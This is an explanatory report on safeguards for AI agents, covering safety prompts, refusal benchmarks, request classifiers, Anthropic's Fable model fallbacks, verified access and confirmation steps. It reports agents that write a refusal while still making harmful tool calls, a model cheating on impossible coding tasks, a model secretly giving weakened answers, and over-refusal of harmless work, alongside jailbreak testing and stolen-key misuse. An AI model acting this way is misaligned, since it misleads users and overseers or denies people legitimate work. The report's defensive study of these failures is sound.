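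The experts deliberately ignored the user's stated intent. That goes too far for a general-purpose agent, because a request to find out when someone leaves work may be wrong only because of its purpose. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a more flexible approach from Scale AI, a company that tests models for their developers. Its graders give no credit for a cover story, such as a claim to be a penetration tester (someone hired to attack a client's systems to find weaknesses). But they treat a request as more serious if it names a victim. If a model provides a working vulnerability scanner, they rate this as a medium problem when the user asked to check their own code and as a critical one when the user named a target.

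This asymmetry makes sense because anyone can invent an innocent purpose, but few people invent a guilty one. A safety prompt can apply the same principle by telling the agent to count statements that make a request look worse without corroboration, but to accept a claim of permission only when a source the user can't edit supports it. Current models need this instruction. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5.

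For a company that rents out servers and offers its customers a support agent, a safety prompt along these lines might read as follows (the example is invented):

> Work only on servers listed in the customer's account. Before you read stored passwords, delete logs or change access rights, open the change ticket and check that it covers this action. A statement in the chat does not replace the ticket. Never send a message that threatens or deceives anyone. If part of a task breaks these rules, say so in one sentence and make no tool call for that part. Finish the parts that are allowed.

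The prompt forbids acts rather than topics, and it specifies which fact decides a borderline case and where to find it. It also specifies what to do instead of acting, because a model can write a refusal and still act. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven small open-weight models a tool for fetching web pages and 296 harmful requests that each included a relevant web address. In 33.6% of the cases where a model called the tool, it also wrote a refusal in the same turn. A user would have read that the agent had declined, although it had already made the call.

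One of the models, Mistral-7B, often did the reverse. It fetched the page for only 7.8% of the harmful requests, but gave a harmful answer from memory on another 59.5%. A safety prompt therefore has to forbid both the tool call and the harmful answer, and anyone testing it has to read the log of tool calls as well as the agent's messages.

### The same request with and without tools

The best current models already refuse nearly all openly harmful hacking requests sent as a single chat message. In September 2026, Scale AI tested six models on 1,849 such prompts. The human-written prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability, from reconnaissance to data theft, and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A language model judged the responses, counting a violation when a response was oriented toward attack and specific enough to act on. According to Oathout and colleagues, the most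 permissive model, which has open weights, produced a violation on 44% of the prompts. Every closed model stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1%.

The same models may not refuse as reliably when they act as agents, and Oathout and colleagues themselves recommend testing a model as a coding agent that writes and runs code. Several experiments from 2026 compare refusals of the same request with and without tools. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six leading models in six regulated fields and found that models which refused a harmful request in words still attempted forbidden tool calls.

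Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured this gap more narrowly. They wrote 2,304 prompts, half of them harmful, about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request came in three forms: as ordinary chat, with tools available, and with tools plus wording that put pressure on the model. The tools could do things like transfer money or change a student's grade, but the researchers only recorded the calls and did not run them. Twenty fixed rules, written as code, checked whether a call was unsafe, for example because it requested protected data or left a required approval blank. The main measure covers only requests that the model refused in chat:

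$$\Delta = \frac{\text{requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools}}{\text{requests refused in chat}}$$

A model that seldom refuses in chat can't distort this number, because the requests it accepted drop out.

| Model | Refused in chat | Of those, unsafe call with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% |
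| Command R7B | 67% | 10% |

Command R7B looks best mainly because it rarely used tools. It called one on only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. Pressure in the wording made much less difference than the tools did. It raised Qwen's figure to 66% and Mistral's to 35%, but did not raise the other three models' figures.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the experiment. The versions with tools also mention specific tools, so the wording changes along with the setting. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) avoided this by keeping AgentHarm's requests unchanged and changing only the instructions and tools around them. They tested eight open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The averages below are calculated from their results for each model.

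| What the model was given | Average refusal rate | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 92% | 73% to 100% |
| Instructions for an agent, but no tools | 94% | 81% to 99% |
| Tools visible, told to answer in words | 77% | 55% to 89% |
| The same, plus a standing instruction to call tools | 69% | 40% to 85% |
| Tools visible, told to carry out the task | 53% | 10% to 79% |

Telling a model that it was an agent had no consistent effect on refusals. Models refused less often once they had tools, even when told to reply only in words, and less often still when told to act. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate fell from 94% of the requests to 10%.

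Part of the cause may be the way developers describe tools to a model. They usually use a structured format, with brackets, field names and data types, which the model follows when it writes a call. Pan and colleagues measured how clearly the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B separated harmful requests from harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.93 in chat and 0.74 with the full agent set-up. It rose to 0.89 when the researchers rewrote the same tool descriptions as plain text, but only to 0.78 when they kept the structure and replaced the words with nonsense. This suggests that the format causes most of the drop, whatever the tools do. The researchers' tentative explanation is that training on tool use repeatedly pairs this format with taking action, so the format itself becomes a cue to act.

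The models still seem to recognize harmful requests when they have tools. Rodríguez and colleagues could tell from the models' internal activity whether a request was harmful, but a request had to register as considerably more harmful than without tools before the model refused it. That fits the Fudan finding that phone agents could label most harmful tasks correctly and still carry them out. But this higher threshold is probably not the full explanation. Gupta and colleagues found that an internal signal linked to refusal was weaker with tools in four of their five models. When they restored the signal to its chat level, most of the unsafe calls remained in four of the five, and most of the calls that disappeared did so because the model stopped using tools altogether.

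Studying a model's internal activity requires access to its weights, so these studies cover open models, many of them small and from 2024 or 2025. Cartagena and Teixeira's results indicate that larger commercial models also have the gap, but they don't show that the cause is the same.

### What added instructions achieved

Pan and colleagues tried AgentHarm's own safety prompt on four models. They report each model's refusal rate on the 176 harmful tasks and its accuracy on the combined set of those tasks and 176 matched harmless ones. Because the two groups are the same size, the share of harmless tasks a model handled correctly is twice its accuracy, minus its refusal rate. The last two columns come from that calculation.

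| Model | Harmful refused, no prompt | Harmful refused, with prompt | Harmless handled, no prompt | Harmless handled, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 30% | 99% | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11% | 46% | 98% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40% | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 39% | 43% | 94% | 93% |

With the prompt, Llama refused 30% of the harmful tasks but also failed on 29% of the harmless ones, so it had become more cautious without getting any better at telling them apart. Its refusals alone would make the prompt look much more helpful than it was. For Qwen, the benefit of the same prompt outweighed the loss on harmless tasks. The two commercial models refused only slightly more harmful tasks with the prompt, and their performance on harmless ones barely fell.

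Pan and colleagues also tested a separate check in which the same model first answers whether the request is unsafe, with the tools described in plain text. Only requests that pass go on to the normal agent. This check raised the average refusal rate from 24% to 71%, compared with 42% for the safety prompt. The agent handled about the same share of harmless tasks with the check (89%) as with the prompt (90%). As with the self-check in the phone study, the separate check worked better than a prompt, but it requires an extra call to the model.

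Other tests also found that safety instructions help but don't eliminate unsafe behavior. Gupta and colleagues compared neutral standing instructions with ones that included explicit safety reminders. Averaged over the five models, the reminders cut unsafe calls on requests refused in chat from 32% to 16%. Gemma's rate fell from 25% to 3% and Qwen's from 63% to 39%, while Mistral's barely changed. A third version, which encouraged efficient use of tools, raised Mistral's rate from 25% to 49% and Command R7B's from 8% to 18%. Developers should therefore also reread the rest of the standing instructions, because a line encouraging efficiency can counteract the safety prompt.

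Cartagena and Teixeira found that the wording of the standing instructions changed the safety of tool calls by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model. Even under their safety-reinforced instructions, models refused in words but attempted the forbidden call anyway in 219 cases. Because the effect of wording varies so much between models, a safety prompt tested on one model has to be tested again before it is used with another.

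The warning's placement matters less than one might hope. Nawal and colleagues put it in the standing instructions, in the description of the web tool, or in both. Across the six models with complete runs, the warnings reduced tool calls on harmful requests by 14.2 percentage points on average. With the warning in both places, the models still called the tool on between 6% and 72% of the harmful requests. Fetching a page does no damage by itself, so these rates may not apply to tools that send messages or move money.

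A developer can also repeat the warning during the task, for instance each time the agent uses a particular tool. There is little public evidence on how well this works. Anthropic has tested its coding agent with such a reminder attached to the file tool. *Claude Code*, an unofficial web summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Mythos Preview without the reminder refused 96.7% of malicious coding tasks and succeeded on 92.8% of harmless and dual-use ones. It reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the reminder refused 80.9% and succeeded on 97.5%. Because the two tests used different models, comparing them can't show what effect the reminder has.

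The summary includes a comparison within a single model, but it covers the model's own cheating, not misuse by a user. On coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, Claude Mythos Preview cheated 37.5% of the time without an instruction not to cheat and 20% of the time with one.

Anthropic has published more direct evidence for chat. In July 2026, it reported that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with claude.ai's safety instructions than with no standing instructions. It reported the same for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. So safety instructions help even models with extensive safety training.

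### Testing whether the agent refuses the right tasks

Oathout and colleagues also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure because, they say, most people who ask a model for help with security are developers, students and defenders. They write four versions of each topic and check that the model becomes more cautious only as the risk rises.

AgentHarm applies a similar idea to agents. It has 176 harmful tasks across 11 categories of harm, and each task has a similar but harmless counterpart that uses similar tools. The benchmark scores the agent on how much of each task it completes. A safeguard that only makes the agent more cautious overall will lower its scores on both the harmful and the harmless tasks.

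Even in such pairs, the harmful task may sound more alarming, or require more skill, than the harmless one. An agent that reacts to alarming words would then score well without understanding what is allowed. *AGENTBOUNDARY* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) uses four versions of the same task, varying how risky it looks independently of whether it is permitted. For the server company's agent, one version might ask it to wipe a customer's access logs, with a ticket that approves exactly this. Another might ask it to do a routine tidy of old files that turn out to belong to a different customer. The agent often learns the deciding fact only after it has started work and opened the relevant record.

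The researchers tested 17 systems on 1,000 such sets of tasks. These are some of the results:

| Model | Risky-looking but authorized tasks completed | Safe on routine-looking but unauthorized tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |

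The two Qwen rows suggest that caution explains most of the uncompleted tasks, at least for that model, though some may reflect a lack of skill. The uncensored version, which lacks the usual refusals, completed 90% of the authorized tasks, while the normal version completed 37%. Removing the caution altogether is not a solution, because the uncensored version was unsafe on a third of the unauthorized tasks.

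However, equally safe systems in the table differed in usefulness. Kimi K3 was as safe as GPT-5.5 and completed twice as many of the authorized tasks. The software around the model also affected completion. GPT-5.5 completed 28.1% of these tasks in the coding agent Codex and 36.6% in OpenClaw, whose instructions push the agent to keep using its tools until the task is done. Its safety score was about 99% in both. Yang and colleagues then added a small module that revised the agent's reasoning just before each action, using what it had learned so far. Across ten systems, this increased completion of authorized tasks by an average of 18.2 points and safety on unauthorized ones by 5.4 points.

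These percentages come from tasks that the researchers designed to look suspicious, so they are weak evidence of how often GPT-5.5 refuses ordinary work. The tests also used tools simulated by a language model.

*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) likewise pairs forbidden tasks with permitted "safe twins" and counts correct refusals separately from over-refusals. In its preliminary results, GPT-5.6 Sol over-refused at a rate of 7% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 17%. The two models with the highest over-refusal rates, Mistral Large 3 at 33% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 30%, also had high rates of unsafe completion, at 58% and 41%. More over-refusal therefore doesn't always mean more safety, since a model with poor judgement can make both mistakes often. But the two can still increase together from one version of a model to the next. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet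 5 refused malicious requests in its coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 and also over-refused more.

### Combining the two scores

To compare safeguards, it is convenient to have one number that falls when either kind of mistake becomes common. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, a different group from the one behind the phone study, define a helpfulness–safety score for AgentHarm:

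$$HS = \frac{2B(1-H)}{B + (1-H)}$$

$B$ is the agent's score on the harmless tasks and $H$ is its score on the harmful ones, both between 0 and 1. $1-H$ therefore measures how much harm the agent avoided. The formula is the harmonic mean of $B$ and $1-H$, which stays close to the lower of the two. An agent scores 0 if it refuses every task ($B = 0$) or completes every harmful one ($H = 1$).

One result from the same paper shows why this is useful. When the researchers put ShieldLM-14B, an existing safety checker, in front of an agent built on Qwen3-32B, the harm score dropped from 0.77 to below 0.01, but HS also fell, from 0.36 to 0.24. The formula implies that the score on harmless tasks fell from about 0.86 to 0.14.

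HS can also hide large differences in behavior. With another checker, gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, the same agent had an HS of 0.37, almost the same as with no checker. But the agent did most of the harmful work without a checker, and very little work of any kind with this one. Reports of HS should therefore include $B$ and $H$.

Suppose a developer adds a safety prompt, and $B$ falls from 0.80 to 0.65 while $H$ falls from 0.50 to 0.20. (These numbers are invented.) The combined score goes up:

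$$HS_{\text{before}} = \frac{2 \times 0.80 \times 0.50}{0.80 + 0.50} \approx 0.62 \qquad HS_{\text{after}} = \frac{2 \times 0.65 \times 0.80}{0.65 + 0.80} \approx 0.72$$

By this measure the prompt is an improvement. Whether it is worth having depends on two things that HS leaves out: how common harmful requests are, and how bad each kind of mistake is. Let $p$ be the share of requests that are harmful, $C_H$ the cost of a completed harmful task and $C_B$ the cost of a lost legitimate one. The prompt pays off if

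$$p \times 0.30 \times C_H > (1-p) \times 0.15 \times C_B$$

If a harmful task and a lost legitimate one are equally bad, the prompt's benefits and losses balance when a third of all requests are harmful, but few services get that many. At the earlier example's rate of 100 harmful requests in 100,000, the prompt prevents the equivalent of 30 harmful tasks and loses the equivalent of about 14,985 legitimate ones. To break even, each harmful task would have to be about 500 times as bad as a lost legitimate one. The prompt could be worthwhile if the harm is an emptied bank account and the honest user only has to do a chore by hand, but it isn't if the harm is a rude comment and the lost task is somebody's tax return.

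The calculation also assumes that refusing a task prevents it. An attacker who wants a piece of code can ask a more permissive model, so refusing may protect nobody, as Oathout and colleagues point out for basic security questions. The server company's agent is different because no other model can reach those servers. A strict safety prompt is therefore easiest to justify for tools that give users access to something they couldn't get elsewhere, and a deployer can limit the strict wording to those tools.

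## Screening requests with a classifier

Unlike a safety prompt, a request classifier judges the request before the agent starts. The small classifier in the phone study caught every harmful task but flagged one in nine harmless tasks. Most of the work in building a classifier is reducing these false alarms.

### From a written policy to a decision

The developer first writes down which requests to stop. As with a safety prompt, a general ban on hacking is too vague. Anthropic published the policy behind the cybersecurity classifiers for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. The policy has four classes. "Dual use" help can serve either an attacker or a defender. An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to break into a system.

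| Class | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, password attacks, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, but still block a large fraction |
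| Benign | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

Even the prohibited class includes things defenders regularly do, such as testing whether a program can evade antivirus software. Anthropic blocks these because they help attackers far more than defenders.

The developer then needs many examples of both allowed and forbidden requests. Real harmful requests are rare, so Anthropic has a language model write artificial ones based on the policy, which it calls a constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper that introduced this method, also describes adding altered copies of the examples and large pools of harmless text, which help the classifier learn what not to flag.

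The trained classifier gives each request a score, and the developer chooses a threshold above which a request counts as flagged. A lower threshold misses fewer harmful requests but stops more harmless ones. If the score $s$ is a reliable probability that the request is harmful, the right threshold follows from the two costs in the previous section, $C_H$ for a completed harmful task and $C_B$ for a lost legitimate one. Flagging is worthwhile when

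$$s\,C_H > (1-s)\,C_B \quad\text{or}\quad s > \frac{C_B}{C_B + C_H}$$

If missing a harmful request is 999 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the developer should block any request with more than a 0.001 probability of being harmful, even one that is 99.8% likely to be harmless. Raw classifier scores are often poor estimates of probability, so developers test thresholds on labelled examples and real traffic. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that it believes are probably harmless, and calls this band of requests the "safety margin".

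When a classifier flags a request, the provider can block it, send it to a weaker model, let it through but log it, or ask a person to review it. The provider can also combine these actions. In 2025, Anthropic described a system in which fast classifiers block requests immediately and more powerful ones later search the records for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards.

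### General, prompted and two-stage classifiers

A small business can start with a general moderation model, already trained to recognise common categories such as hate, threats and sexual content. These models are usually cheap and fast, but their categories may not fit an agent's work. A request to like five hundred posts, for example, contains nothing hateful or threatening. A ready-made checker can also be far too strict. ShieldLM-14B, mentioned in the previous section, stopped nearly all the harm but also most of the legitimate work.

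Another option is to give a general-purpose language model the written policy and ask it to label each request. The business needs no training data and can change the policy quickly, but it pays for an extra model call for each request. A larger model isn't necessarily more accurate, as GPT-5.4's misses in the phone study showed. Anthropic uses both prompted Claude models and Claude models specially trained as classifiers.

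Running a good classifier on every request is expensive when nearly all requests are harmless. A two-stage system, or cascade, uses a cheap check on everything and sends only suspicious requests to a costlier one. If the first check costs $c_1$, the second costs $c_2$, and the first passes on a share $e$ of requests, the average cost per request is

$$c_1 + e\,c_2$$

Suppose the first check uses 1 unit of compute per request, the more thorough second check uses 50, and 5% of requests go on to the second. The average is then 3.5 units per request, compared with 50 if every request went straight to the second check. The first check can be oversensitive, since a wrong flag leads only to a closer look. But it has to miss very little, because the second check never receives the requests that the first one lets through.

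### Constitutional Classifiers from 2025 to 2026

The system in *Constitutional Classifiers* has one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. The output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop the model partway. Checking the output helps because an attacker can disguise a question, but a useful answer still has to contain the dangerous information. The attacker might also ask the model to disguise its answer, and the input classifier is meant to catch such requests.

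People spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early version of Anthropic's classifier, and none found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most of a set of forbidden questions. However, Luta Security, a security consultancy, points out that Anthropic itself considered this early prototype impractical because it "refused too many harmless queries". A later version was much more practical. It increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. Because the attacks targeted the early version, they are not direct evidence of how well the later one resists jailbreaks.

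*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) describes a successor that uses less compute. Its "exchange classifier" reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it, because a passage that looks harmless alone may be the answer to a dangerous question. The classifiers run in a cascade, so most traffic never reaches the ones that use more compute.

The successor also uses linear probes. While a language model reads and writes, it computes thousands of internal numbers, its activations. A probe multiplies each of them by a learned weight and adds up the results:

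$$s = w_1a_1 + w_2a_2 + \dots + w_na_n + b$$

Here each $a$ is an activation, each $w$ is its weight and $b$ is a constant. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Perez and Sharma combine probes with separate classifiers and report that this improves robustness and reduces the computation needed.

| | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks by human testers | Over 3,000 hours, on an early version | Over 1,700 hours |
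| Refusals on real traffic | 0.38 points more than without classifiers | 0.05% |
| Computing cost | 23.7% more than without classifiers | One-fortieth of a baseline exchange classifier |

The refusal rate appears to have fallen substantially, to roughly one request in 2,000. The cost figures aren't comparable, because the fortyfold saving is measured against the researchers' own unoptimised exchange classifier, not the 2025 system. The robustness result means only that no attack produced answers to all eight of the test's forbidden questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. An attack that succeeded on a few of them could still be dangerous, but would not count against this result.

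### Why most flags can be wrong

The phone study's small classifier had a false positive rate of 11.1%. If 100 of every 100,000 requests were harmful, as in the earlier example, it would flag all 100 harmful requests and about 11,100 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

In general, if a share $p$ of requests is harmful, and the classifier has a false negative rate $m$ and a false positive rate $f$, the share of its flags that are right is

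$$\frac{p(1-m)}{p(1-m) + (1-p)f}$$

For at least half the flags to be right, the classifier must wrongly flag no more than 100 of the 99,900 harmless requests, a false positive rate of about 0.1%. The table assumes that the classifier flags every harmful request.

| False positive rate | False alarms per 100,000 requests | Flags that are right, if 100 requests are harmful | Flags that are right, if one request is harmful |
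|---|---|---|---|
| 11.1% | about 11,100 | 0.9% | 0.01% |
| 1% | about 1,000 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 50% | 1% |
| 0.05% | about 50 | 67% | 2% |

The last column is closer to the situation for rare misuse such as biological weapons. There, even an excellent classifier's flags would be wrong 49 times out of 50. That may be acceptable if a flag only means that one honest user in 2,000 gets a worse answer, but closing accounts or calling the police because of such a flag would be indefensible. Human review at an 11.1% false positive rate is also impractical for most businesses, since somebody would have to read over 11,000 requests to find 100.

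A cascade can help here as well. If the small classifier passes its 11,200 or so flags to a second one that wrongly flags only 1% of harmless requests, about 111 false alarms remain and nearly half of the final flags are correct. This assumes that the second classifier is as accurate on these requests as on ordinary ones, which is optimistic because different classifiers often misclassify the same requests.

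The phone study's test set was far too small to tell whether a classifier meets the 0.1% target. It had 144 harmless tasks, and a classifier could flag none of them and still have an actual false positive rate of up to about 2%. A developer would need about 3,000 harmless requests in a row without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is under 0.1%. Even a 0.1% rate can cause frequent false alarms for an agent whose requests are checked many times. If a session involves 100 checks, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, nearly one in ten harmless sessions will include at least one.

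### How Claude Fable handles flagged requests

Anthropic has applied these ideas on a large scale with Claude Fable 5, which it released on June 9, 2026. Claude Mythos 5, released at the same time, is the same model with some safeguards lifted for vetted users. When Fable's classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead and the user received a notice. The same happened with suspected distillation, which means training a competing model on Claude's outputs. These fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes correct flags and counts sessions, which can contain many requests, so it isn't a false positive rate.

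Fallback makes false alarms less harmful, since the user still gets an answer from a good model. This lowers $C_B$ in the threshold formula, so it makes sense to flag more requests. But fallback withholds only the stronger model's additional ability, so any harm Opus 4.8 can do remains possible unless its own safeguards prevent it.

Anthropic reported strong resistance to attack. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing through a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. An outside partner sent single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test.

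Making the classifier this robust also made it block harmless requests from honest users. SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, as saying that the model rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". In a test published by the website seconds0, Fable's classifier blocked 43 of 120 harmless multiple-choice exam questions, all of which Opus 4.8 answered. The classifier blocked every question in high-school biology and 73% of those in virology, but none in mathematics or philosophy.

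The classifier was largely following its policy, although the site called the block a misfire. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company intentionally blocked nearly all biology questions at launch so that people could use the model for other things while researchers refined the classifier. A high-school question was a false positive in the sense that it was harmless, but the rule was broad enough to cover it, so more accurate training alone would not have fixed the problem.

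#### The June suspension

Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until July 1.

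Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Luta Security objects that defenders do such work every day. The objection is persuasive in this case, because an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere, while defenders using Fable were interrupted more often.

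#### Narrower safeguards

In August, Anthropic reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. The company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments, produced new training examples and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the classifier still generally flagged dangerous and dual-use research. Most everyday medical questions now go through, but questions about drug design and virology still cause a fallback.

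The next version, Fable 5.1, followed in September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the cybersecurity safeguards intervened about 60% less often per session in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Part of this drop came from a rule change rather than better classification. Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for vulnerabilities, but it is still not allowed to develop exploits for them.

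Scores in the same announcement give a rough estimate of how much the remaining safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of coding tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its safeguards on and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Both are the same underlying model, so the safeguards probably explain most of the difference.

In the system card for these models, Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5, and that it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. Critical is the top level of a draft scale that rates jailbreaks by how much new ability they give an attacker, how many kinds of task they work on, how easily they can be turned into an attack, and how easy they are to find. Less serious jailbreaks may still exist.

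Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), from November, keeps the division between a guarded public model and a less restricted one for approved organisations. The current rules for all Fable models appear in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*:

| Flagged request | Result |
|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers |
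| Dual-use biology and chemistry | Opus 5 answers |
| A narrow set of tasks in developing advanced language models | Opus 5 answers |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | Blocked, with no fallback |

The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so an agent can trigger a fallback by opening a web page that its user has never seen. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation then stays with Opus unless the user switches back. Developers who use the model through its API have to set up the fallback themselves. If they don't, the flagged request stops, which could leave an agent's task half done.

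#### Visible and hidden limits

Fortune (2026) reported that, at launch, Fable 5 also gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about AI development without telling users. Anthropic put these requests at roughly 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and replaced the weakened answers with a visible fallback, as the software developer Simon Willison recorded on his blog.

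Hidden limits are especially bad for agents, because a user may build further work on a result that the provider has deliberately made worse. But a visible fallback helps attackers, who learn which wordings trigger the classifier and can keep trying others. Anthropic makes repeated attempts more expensive by charging for some requests that its classifiers stop before the model writes anything. It charges only for such requests about biology, distillation and language-model development, the categories in which it says false positives are rarest.

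Fallbacks also make a model harder to evaluate. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully test Fable 5 because the system refused some of their prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8.

### Topics that suit a classifier

Classifiers work best on narrow topics where the possible harm is severe. For example, few people need help making a dangerous virus more transmissible, so blocking such requests inconveniences few honest users. The harm also lies mainly in the information, and a classifier can check the text for that. Because a single miss could be catastrophic, a provider can justify a very low threshold for blocking.

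Legitimate biology can involve the same work as dangerous biology. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic also gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A sophisticated attacker can describe dangerous work as ordinary research of this kind. A provider can still decide to accept that its classifier will block some drug research, at least until it has another way to give the researchers access.

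That trade-off is much worse for fraud and harassment. An offer to invest in something that doesn't exist can have the same wording as an honest one, and "I know where you live" may be a threat or a joke between friends. Honest people send a great many similar messages, so a low threshold would disrupt ordinary life to prevent harms that are usually smaller than a pandemic. Sending these requests to a weaker model wouldn't help much, because it can write a convincing threat too. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers don't cover fraud and scams unless they involve malware or other hacking, although the company has separate classifiers for some related topics.

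Security requests are also hard to classify, because legitimate and malicious ones can be identical. A penetration tester with a signed contract and a thief who wants to rob a company's customers could both ask an agent to test the company's login page against a list of stolen passwords, and the agent could take the same actions for both. Anthropic says of its high-risk class that the difference is who is doing the work and with what authorization. A better classifier cannot determine this from the wording, just as it cannot recognise a split task from one harmless-looking part.

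### Verified access

Providers can respond by checking the person instead of the request. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program gives approved security professionals models with fewer cybersecurity restrictions, and its Life Sciences Verification Program does the same for biology. The life-sciences programme lifts only the restrictions that would get in the way of its members' work, so an approved biologist still faces the cybersecurity safeguards. This limits the damage if the approval was a mistake.

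Giving approved users wider access lets a provider keep strict rules for the public without stopping all professional work, but it leaves out people who can't get approval. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, only a set of US organisations had access. Students, hobbyists and small foreign firms may have equally legitimate reasons to test their own systems, and a programme built around established institutions will probably reach them last.

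An identity check also can't show what someone will do later. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker who broke into companies and extorted them, and who claimed to have collected legitimate bug-bounty payments from two of them. Those payments would have looked like evidence of good character on an application form.

Someone can also steal an approved user's access. The same report describes criminals who stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that each request made with a stolen key looks ordinary on its own. The provider has to look for unusual behaviour over a longer period, and this monitoring matters more for accounts with fewer restrictions.

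Monitoring requires records, which many customers don't want to hand over. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic required all customers to let it keep their traffic for 30 days. Law firms, banks and drug companies often have rules about who may read such material. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announces a compromise in which the records stay in cloud storage that the customer controls and, by default, the customer's own staff do any human review. This should work well against a thief with a stolen key, because the customer wants to catch the thief too. It offers less protection if the person misusing the model runs the review.

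## Asking a person to confirm an action

Verified access checks who someone is before they use the agent, while a confirmation step requires a person to approve a specific action before the agent takes it. Its value depends on who that person is. Most agents ask the user, who may well notice a mistake or that the agent has been hijacked, but will approve a threatening message they dictated.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) lists user confirmations as a defence against prompt injection and the agent's mistakes, but not against users who ask for something harmful. The defences it lists against those users are safety training and "watch mode", which pauses the agent on sensitive sites when the user leaves or becomes inactive.

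Watch mode may help a little against misuse because it makes the user stay at the screen. Confirmations have the same side effect. Assuming each approval takes ten seconds, a user posting two hundred fake restaurant reviews would spend about half an hour approving them one by one, which is a nuisance but much quicker than writing them.

### Which actions need approval

For Operator, OpenAI sorted actions by how much harm they could do and how easy that harm would be to reverse. Before adding safeguards, the company ran the model on 100 everyday tasks and found 13 errors. Eight were easy to undo within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. Operator needs approval for actions such as making a purchase, sending an email or deleting a calendar event. OpenAI had users take over the browser to type in passwords and card details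 themselves.

Sharing data is easier to overlook than paying or deleting, because it can look like routine form-filling. The ChatGPT agent card mentions the risk that the agent types personal information into an online form without the user expecting it. Changing who can open a document also shares data, and OpenAI treats this as a critical action that needs approval.

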